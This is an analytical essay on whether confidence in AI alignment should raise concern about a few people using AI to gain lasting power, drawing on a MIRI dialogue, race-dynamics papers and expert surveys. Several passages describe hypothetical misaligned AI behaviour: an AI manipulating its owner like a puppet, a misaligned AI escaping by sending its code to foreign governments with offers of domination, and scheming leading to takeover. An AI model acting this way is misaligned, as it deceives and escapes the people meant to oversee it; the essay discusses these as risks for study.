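Joe Rogero, who works on MIRI's communications team, makes this case in *A conversation on concentration of power*, a dialogue he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 April 2026. It is a polished version of a conversation he has had at least twice. Norm fears that a few technologists will build superintelligence and use it to rule the world forever. Joe thinks this is possible but not at all likely. Norm gives the example of an AI that Elon Musk has built to do whatever Musk wants, and Joe asks Norm to imagine being that AI.

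They imagine an AI that does exactly what Musk says. Musk tells it to make Mars habitable. That takes an enormous amount of material, so the AI uses up the Earth, which is a large source nearby. Musk could add an instruction to leave people enough to live on comfortably, but the AI would then have to decide how much is enough. However many instructions he adds, the AI will still have to make some decisions for itself.

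Norm suggests an AI that follows Musk's intentions instead. Joe asks whether it may cut down all, or perhaps half, of California's redwoods to make room for solar panels, and whether Musk would rather keep the ancient trees or reach Mars a few months sooner. People may also try to stop the project by force if it skips the usual permits. The AI could ask Musk about every such choice, which would slow it down enormously, or it could predict his answers. A superintelligence would be good at predicting them, but Musk wouldn't know he minded some things until he saw them happen.

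Musk's wishes also conflict with one another, as everybody's do. He might give opposite answers depending on how the AI words a question. He has changed over the years, so the AI has to choose between what he used to want and what he wants now. It can't avoid influencing him, because every conversation pushes him in some direction. If he gets drunk and orders it to forget the redwoods and hurry up, an AI that obeys will destroy something he will miss in the morning. An AI that would obey him in any state also has a reason to steer him towards wanting whatever is easiest to provide, and Joe expects it to end up operating him like a puppet.

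To serve Musk well, the AI would have to care about what he would want on reflection, including what kind of person he would want to become. Norm recognises this as coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought harder. Yudkowsky meant it to cover everybody, partly so that nobody would have a reason to fight over whose wishes came first. Serving one man would require nearly all of the same solution. Joe thinks that an AI with that much power would be unsafe even if it were almost right about Musk, and that in the vast majority of cases where Musk tried this, everyone would die.

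Joe fully agrees that present-day AI already threatens to concentrate power through surveillance, censorship and automation, and says the Chinese government could find it a more versatile tool of oppression than any it has had. He also grants that the problem returns if somebody solves alignment, because whoever can make an AI serve everyone's wishes can probably make it serve one person's. The outcome would then depend on that person. Joe hopes that most people are fairly kind, and that a ruler who cares about his friends would also have to care about the people his friends care about. He still thinks rule by even a kind person would waste much of humanity's potential, and that rule by a "moral monster" would be far worse. But he expects governance, transparency and a better understanding of minds to make this second problem solvable.

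### How much obedience a dictator needs

The dialogue gives good reasons to doubt that anyone could hand the whole future to a superintelligence and like the result. It is less convincing about a ruler with smaller ambitions. Rebuilding a planet quickly raises countless questions that nobody has thought about, but a president who wants to stay in office could ask for much less. He could tell his AI to stop the generals from talking to one another and to do nothing else without asking him. The AI would still keep him in power even if it misjudged his other values, such as how much he cares about redwoods.

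That reply fails if the AI has aims of its own and is waiting for a chance to pursue them. But then the pessimists' case depends on the older argument that nobody can reliably give an AI any particular goal, and the conflicts among Musk's wishes add little to that argument. Joe more or less accepts this. He says he would be much less worried if people only had to choose whose values an AI should uphold, but that so far nobody can get AI to uphold particular values reliably.

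The national security site Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven, arguing that the risk depends on how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Surveys don't support MIRI's degree of confidence either. Rendall and colleagues cite one from 2023 in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. That is alarming, but well short of a consensus that it is inevitable. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned power-seeking was a large existential risk or that it was none.

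A pessimist's degree of confidence matters because the chance that anyone rules through obedient superintelligence can't exceed the chance that it can be aligned. Someone who is 99% sure that nobody can align it can put that danger at 1% or less without knowing anything about politics. For someone who is 80% sure, the limit is 20%, so he needs to know something about presidents and chief executives before calling the danger small.

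### Weaker AI, sooner

A commenter on Rogero's dialogue objected that concentrated power doesn't need superintelligence, since a stable police state would take less capable AI than exterminating humanity. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* names automation as the main cause of such concentration, ahead of one group gaining a decisive lead through AI that rapidly improves itself. Rogero's argument applies mainly to the decisive lead, since that group would be relying on AI far cleverer than any human. It has little bearing on automation, because a government can replace its police clerks with AI of ordinary ability without working out what the president would want for the next billion years.

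Such a regime should concern pessimists even if it would be brief. They can reply that it would last only until somebody built superintelligence, which would kill the dictator along with everybody else. But if superintelligence is five years away, governments would have to decide during those five years whether to stop building AI. Anyone who thinks humanity's survival depends on that decision should care a great deal about who makes it and whether scientists can still tell them they are wrong.

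The reply also becomes weaker if the pessimists get their way. Suppose governments agree to ban superintelligence, and the ban holds for a century. AI good enough to watch and police a population would already exist by then, and no superintelligence would come to end the regimes that use it. A successful ban would therefore make control of weaker AI one of the largest dangers left. Rogero's concession about present-day AI allows for this, but his dialogue is almost entirely about superintelligence.

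### Racing for a prize nobody can keep

People who believe, even mistakenly, that they can control superintelligence will race to build it. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" OpenAI was founded partly to keep Google from having the most advanced AI to itself, so the fear that the wrong people would control AI helped start the competition that pessimists now want to stop. Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch badly damaged humanity's chances of survival.

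Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example of how this fear can make a gamble look sensible. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese dominance just as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, because a 10% chance of disaster is better than 20%.

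If the same government believed it had a 50% chance of losing control, it would hold back. A government that accepted the pessimists' estimate would have no reason to race, since China would gain nothing by winning either. A speaker quoted in *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI* says of uncontrolled superintelligence that "it doesn't matter who builds them—us or them". Someone who agrees with him can't consistently call for America to build superintelligence first so that China can't rule the world with it.

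Katzke and Futerman describe the situation between two well-informed governments as a trust dilemma. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and only 1 if both race. Neither gains by racing unless it expects the other to race, so reliable inspections might be enough to prevent a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would do better by racing no matter what the other did.

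Rivalry could also help a misaligned AI escape. Rendall and colleagues cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send copies of its code to foreign governments, along with engineering instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. It would presumably choose governments with little to lose. Such an offer would only tempt people already in a power struggle, which gives pessimists a reason not to treat human power struggles as a side issue.

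The builder's identity also matters for the simpler reason that some developers are more careful than others. If a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of taking over, a developer with a 30% chance of aligning its AI poses a 35% risk of takeover, while one with a 20% chance poses a 40% risk. That five-point difference is a good reason to prefer the more careful developer. Who builds superintelligence stops mattering only if every developer's chance of aligning it is close to zero.

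### When human tyranny might be worse

The comparison so far has treated takeover and tyranny as equally bad. The pessimist in the earlier example put takeover at 40% and concentrated power at 2%, so concentrated power would become his main worry only if he thought lasting human tyranny was more than twenty times as bad as an AI takeover. Some people apparently do. *The AI Endgame*, a forum post by a newcomer to AI safety, argues that suffering under an aligned AI with a profit-seeking owner may be a greater risk than extinction by a misaligned one. One forum commenter gives humanity about a one in six chance of avoiding doom if somebody builds superintelligence, and in nearly all of those cases expects people to survive as the AI's house pets. The commenter would still choose extinction over superhuman AI that obeyed today's powerful people.

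An AI with strange goals would probably be indifferent to people. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking, who compared such an AI to someone who runs a hydroelectric project and floods an anthill without hating ants. But a human ruler may well hate some group of people, and if machines did all the work, he would lose nothing by tormenting them. Future technology might let him keep his victims alive for a very long time.

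The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis", he said, than to risk the end of humanity. Katzke and Futerman, who quote him, call this position extreme, but there is a good argument for it, since humanity may recover from tyranny but not from extinction. The argument is weaker if the tyrant has an obedient superintelligence that can stop every revolt and perhaps keep him from dying.

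In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few?*, a debate with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it, Seth Herd argues that rulers have been cruel largely because they had rivals and could lose everything, whereas a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would be completely safe. He believes most people wish others more good than harm, so he expects that such a ruler would probably grow kinder over time. He puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at between 1% and 10% for the people most likely to gain control, but says he is very uncertain.

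In reply, cousin_it points to King Leopold II, who was good to the Belgians while being horrible to the Congolese, who had less power to resist him. Leopold at least wanted Congolese labour, whereas a ruler with machines would need nothing from his subjects and might prefer to replace them. Such a ruler would also choose an AI that never contradicted him, so it couldn't be the wise adviser that Herd imagines. A reader of the debate added the example of a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks an AI for and never faces a difficulty unless he requests one. It would be surprising if he grew up to be a good person.

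Leopold's record is better evidence than Herd's psychological argument, because nobody has ever had the security that Herd describes. But suppose Herd is right and at most a tenth of these rulers would produce a horrible outcome, while the rest would do no great harm. The pessimist's 2% then falls to 0.2% or less, and a horrible tyranny would have to be at least two hundred times as bad as a takeover to rank first. Someone thinking of torture that lasts millions of years may accept that figure, but should also ask whether a misaligned AI might cause suffering on that scale.

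MIRI's own assumptions give reason to worry about human rulers. If a superintelligence with slightly wrong values would ruin the future, one that served a single person's values might ruin it for everyone who disagreed with that person. Rogero partly avoids this problem by assuming that most people, on reflection, want others to be happy. He may be right, but this is a claim about human nature that progress on alignment wouldn't make true.

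### Whether alignment work does harm

Anyone who thinks tyranny is much worse than takeover also has to ask whether alignment research is a good idea. On the earlier figures, the research reduces the risk of takeover by five times as much as it increases the risk of concentrated power, so it does more harm than good if tyranny is more than five times as bad as takeover.

A pessimist could therefore believe that tyranny is ten times as bad as takeover, rank takeover as the greater danger because it is so much more likely, and still want alignment researchers to stop. These views are consistent because the ranking depends on how likely alignment is now, while the value of more research depends only on what happens if alignment becomes more likely. The calculation leaves out all the good that obedient AI might do. It also applies only to operator alignment, since an AI that refused to serve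 a tyrant would reduce both risks.

In one forum exchange, a participant raised this worry without endorsing it, writing that if concentrated power could be worse than extinction, work on making AI follow its designers' wishes might be bad even when no better kind of alignment is available. The other participant answered that people who would rather see all of humanity lose power than see some humans keep it should argue for that openly. He added that people who dislike what AI will do for their opponents should oppose AI development itself rather than hope that nobody can control it. This advice is sensible for a political movement but less helpful to a researcher who expects AI development to continue regardless and is deciding what to work on.

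Nielsen objects instead that much alignment work, though well-intentioned, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. According to a LessWrong post, this could happen because AI that is easier to control is easier to sell, so it attracts more investment. The post suggests that researchers consider keeping their safety work private, as many in the field already want to do with work on making AI more capable.

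Some commenters thought this would make matters worse. One said that at least one company would move as fast as it could anyway, so the extra speed hardly mattered. Another said that the alternative to controllable AI was uncontrollable AI, not slower progress. Secrecy would also give little protection against the most likely dictators, because the head of an AI company employs many of the people who do this research, and a president could order the company to hand it over.

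Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success in aligning AGI could make governments and companies careless, much as decades without a nuclear war have led people to assume that deterrence will work forever. Suppose research raises the true chance of alignment from 20% to 40%, which lowers the takeover risk from 40% to 30% if somebody builds superintelligence. If the good news also raises the chance that somebody builds it from 50% to 100%, the overall risk rises from 20% to 30%. This is a reason for researchers to publish their failures as prominently as their successes, and for governments to be slow to believe a company that says it has solved alignment.

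### Pessimists who fear both

Other pessimists, including Aguirre, rate both dangers high. *Keep The Future Human*, his case against building AGI, warns that AGI would probably concentrate vast economic, social and political power, potentially more than nation states have, in very few hands. This seems to conflict with his claim that AI will absorb power instead of granting it, but the two warnings can apply to different stages. AI could make its owners more powerful while it is still a tool, then take that power from them once it is more capable and autonomous. One LessWrong commenter expects that order, with people in control for some years and then about a 70% to 85% chance that AI ends up in control.

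Katzke and Futerman describe the dangers as barriers that a country would have to get past to win the race. It would first have to avoid war with rivals terrified of being overtaken, then keep control of its superintelligence, and finally remain a democracy. Whoever controlled a superintelligence that could defeat any foreign army could also use it at home, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed.

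They give no probabilities for this sequence, but invented ones show why it is coherent to fear both losing control of AI and losing democracy. Suppose the chance of war is 20%. If there is no war, the chance of losing control is 40%, and if the country keeps control, the chance that it stops being a democracy is 50%. Overall, loss of control is then 32% likely and the end of democracy 24%, leaving a 24% chance of avoiding all three. A person with these estimates ranks loss of control first, but thinks that even a country that solved alignment would have a 50% chance of losing its democracy.

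Katzke and Futerman think racing makes every barrier harder to pass. It alarms rivals and leaves engineers less time to develop methods of control. It also requires secrecy, so the public has no say in whose orders the AI will follow or when it should refuse them. They therefore want governments to agree not to build superintelligence and to check that others aren't building it. They expect inspections to be manageable because they assume such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That assumption was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, when companies sell their most capable models to the public and use them to help build the next ones.

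## Survey evidence on whether the two worries rise and fall together

We can't infer what optimists and pessimists generally think from the views of Pope, Barak, Amodei and Yudkowsky, because people who publish essays about AI may be very different from the thousands of researchers who don't. Surveys include some of those researchers.

A survey could test a prediction of the argument from easy alignment. If two people expect equally capable AI and agree about k, the chance that capable and obedient AI leaves a few people in lasting control, then the one who is more confident about alignment should worry more about concentrated power. If people who are more confident about alignment worry less about both misalignment and concentrated power, either they also estimate a lower k or they haven't thought the matter through.

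### What AI researchers said in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, by the research group AI Impacts. The 2,778 respondents had all published at one of six leading AI venues and were 15% of the people the group reached in October 2023. To keep the survey short, the group gave each person a random selection of the questions.

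In one survey, 661 people estimated how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median estimate was 10%. In the same survey, 1,345 people rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

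Both worries were common, but these totals don't show whether the same people had them. About 51% gave loss of control at least a 10% chance. The share seriously concerned about authoritarian rulers could be anywhere from 47% to 100% in that group, and from 45% to 100% among the other 49%. The totals are therefore compatible with the prediction, its opposite, or no relationship.

The wording also makes the answers hard to interpret. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a scenario might concern people because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both. A ruler can control a population with fairly weak AI, so someone worried about present-day surveillance would count among the 73%. When a different group estimated the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or disempowerment in any way, their median was 5%, half the figure for loss of control alone. A narrower danger can't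 be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording or chance differences between the groups must have affected the answers.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. This is a problem for comparing the two worries, because a respondent could have counted a dictator with a robot army as "disempowerment".

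*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) includes a question that separates the two dangers even less clearly. Respondents rated how likely it is that advanced AI will overtake the world's governments and impose a form of government most people don't accept, perhaps with constant surveillance and a ban on religion. Someone who fears rule by AI and someone who fears human rulers using AI might both give a high number.

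The 2023 answers are also old, and forecasts like these change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year in which the combined forecast gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The researchers also expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics without human help. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after three years, though with a mathematician's guidance. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods mentions a 2024 round of the survey with results "coming soon".

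### People who think AI is a tool

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) came closer to the right question. In August 2020 they asked researchers which routes to an AI catastrophe seemed most likely. The 135 people they invited worked at leading AI safety and governance organisations or were independent researchers, and 75 (56%) replied. Few people who dismiss both dangers work at such organisations, so the survey provides little evidence about them.

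The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) included more sceptics. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about two thirds of them from academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements. He found two clusters of belief, which he calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AI would be a tool without its own goals (37% of the sample) also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that catastrophic risks from advanced AI were overstated.

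Taken literally, that last belief is evidence against the prediction, since a dictator can still use a tool. But the other statements were about things like off switches and self-preservation, and many respondents probably took "catastrophic risks" to mean rogue AI. None of the nine statements was about who controls AI. One respondent still wrote that the most pressing risk was not evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

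The speakers in *Why They Disagree* who blame human misuse rather than autonomous AI reason the same way. They say that AI has no will of its own, so the danger comes from people who use it for manipulation, surveillance or weapons. Seven speakers in the same analysis warn that concentrated AI could make authoritarian control permanent. The argument predicts this change of focus, but the counts leave out everyone who thinks AI is a tool and saw no danger worth discussing.

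### Newer panels

Foreign policy experts take concentrated power seriously, but disagree about whether a few actors will control the best AI. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 46% expect the ability to build frontier AI to remain with a few actors in 2035, while 54% expect it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Almost 70% think the leading AI companies will be the most powerful non-state actors by then. Democratic backsliding and companies gaining control of their regulators were among the experts' main concerns. Misalignment does not appear in the published takeaways.

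*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that asked 272 AI experts about both worries in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading one another's reasons. If governments and organisations took no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and misalignment about 17%. They estimated that sensible, cost-effective measures would lower these chances to 11% and 9%. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as lasting authoritarian rule.

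These figures are too close to rank the two dangers. The 95% interval for power centralisation runs from 12% to 25%. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the two averages come from partly different people. "Power centralisation" also included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is much milder than rule by a few.

Every expert chose three top concerns from the full list of 24 risks, and 23.5% chose power centralisation. Checking whether those experts were less likely to choose misalignment would be misleading, because the two worries would seem to compete even if they were unrelated. Someone choosing at random has a 12.5% chance of including misalignment, which drops to 8.7% once power centralisation has taken one of the three places.

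The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is better designed for this purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes its May and June 2026 survey, in which experts made forecasts assuming either slow progress, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, or rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

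The panel also forecast how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. With no assumption about progress, the median expert expected roughly the present number, two. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance of four or more, which would mean at least two of today's eight large democracies had become authoritarian.

Asking everyone to imagine the same AI largely removes differences in capability forecasts. But the institute published group medians, which don't show whether the people who feared an AI catastrophe least feared authoritarianism most. The questions are also imperfect measures of worry about misalignment and concentrated power, because a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could cause the catastrophe, and a democracy could become authoritarian without its leaders having a robot army that obeys them.

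### The missing comparison

The prediction is about individuals, so testing it requires both answers from the same person. It also requires comparing people with similar capability forecasts, because someone who expects AI to stay weak has a reason to dismiss both dangers. Mixing such people with everyone else can reverse the result. In this invented example, each cell gives the number of people who worry about concentrated power:

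| Capability forecast | Among those worried about misalignment | Among those not worried about misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Expect very capable AI | 48 of 80 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Expect weaker AI | 1 of 10 (10%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Everyone | 49 of 90 (54%) | 34 of 110 (31%) |

Within each group, people who don't fear misalignment worry more about concentrated power, as the argument predicts, but in the combined sample they seem to worry much less.

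None of the published results from AI Impacts, Field, Saeri and colleagues or LEAP includes this comparison, but some of the data for it exists. AI Impacts has released its anonymised responses, and its post *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces free code for analysing them. If AI Impacts assigned the questions independently, about 320 people answered both the question about losing control of AI and the one about authoritarian rulers. About 200 of them also forecast when AI would outperform people at every task. With 200 people, an analyst could estimate the correlation to within about 0.14, enough to detect a moderate relationship but not a weak one.

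Newer LEAP forecasts could provide better evidence. The institute already tracks individuals over time, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and skilled forecasters gave nine months apart. An analyst could check whether, for the rapid scenario, people who gave lower estimates of an AI catastrophe also gave higher estimates of democratic decline.

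A new survey could ask each person to estimate four probabilities: that AI becomes capable enough to replace an army and a civil service by a given date, that such AI obeys its controllers, that it takes over if it doesn't obey, and that a few people use it to gain lasting control if it does. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, criticises an earlier LEAP question that offered only three scenarios. Two people who both choose "rapid" may still expect very different things.

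Even a clear result wouldn't prove that anyone is inconsistent, because optimists about alignment may also give k a low value. Researchers would then need to ask them why they trust people or institutions so much.

### Individuals who give both numbers

A few people have published estimates for both dangers. One forum commenter puts the combined chance of gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and loss of democracy at about 40%. The commenter also gives a 20% chance of scheming, and about 10% for scheming that leads to a direct takeover despite developers' precautions. If AI that doesn't scheme is aligned, and the whole 40% comes from aligned AI, then k is 40% divided by 80%, or 50%, which is five times the figure in the worked example. But gradual disempowerment includes futures in which everybody slowly loses influence and no small group takes charge, so the commenter's k for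 rule by a few must be lower.

The comment was a reply to someone who also put the probability of scheming at 20%, but who expected business owners, politicians and consumers to stay aware of what was happening and able to change it. The commenter objected that awareness often isn't enough. AI companies press on despite knowing the risks because they expect competitors to do so anyway, and governments have done too little about climate change despite detailed warnings. The two disagreed about k because they had different views of institutions, even though they gave the same estimate for scheming.

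The optimistic commenter who put extinction below 5% but total risk at about 20% ranked the dangers similarly. These cases show that some people make the inference, but not how many do. People rarely publish a number for a danger they consider silly, so published estimates mostly leave out those who dismiss both dangers.

### Why someone might dismiss both

A low forecast of AI capabilities is the explanation with the most evidence. LEAP's experts gave higher estimates for both an AI catastrophe and democratic decline when they were asked to assume rapid progress. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and that belief was strongly correlated with others about AI risk. Such forecasts may well be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected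 the best AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. People who dismissed both dangers because of forecasts like these should now worry more about both, though the ranking condition means this alone wouldn't change which one they put first.

There is some indirect evidence that general confidence in technology may shape people's views of AI. In Field's survey, respondents who saw AI as a tool also wanted AGI sooner. They may have a general faith in progress, or they may think AI is safe and so see less reason to wait for it. To tell these explanations apart, a survey would also have to ask about other technologies, such as nuclear power or genetic engineering. Optimists about AI can still fear it. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes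 from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Distrust of regulation seems a poor explanation. None of these surveys tests it, and the best-known opponents of AI safety rules, such as Howard and Verdon, are very worried about concentrated power. Most respondents to Buterin's polls preferred delaying a dangerous technology to letting anyone monopolise it. Some people might still play down every danger that a regulator could cite, but we would be guessing at their motives.

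The surveys show little sign that financial interest matters much. Field's industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks were overstated, averaging 3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale, but only about 18 respondents were from industry. In the far larger AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5% in both industry and academia. Working in industry is a crude measure of financial interest, though. A chief executive with billions of dollars in shares has much more at stake than a salaried engineer, and a survey of thousands of researchers can't reveal much about a handful of chief executives.

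Some people may not have thought much about the risks. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Field similarly found that people who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI with almost any goal will seek things like power and self-preservation, were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also had his respondents read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and their views hardly changed.

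People who haven't thought about AI risk also differ from people who have but haven't reconsidered their priorities. The main evidence for the second group is the anecdote in *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* about the researcher who expected alignment by default. He hadn't dismissed concentrated power, but his colleagues pressed him to go on treating misalignment as the priority. A survey could measure how common this is by following people who have become more confident about alignment and asking what they worry about now.
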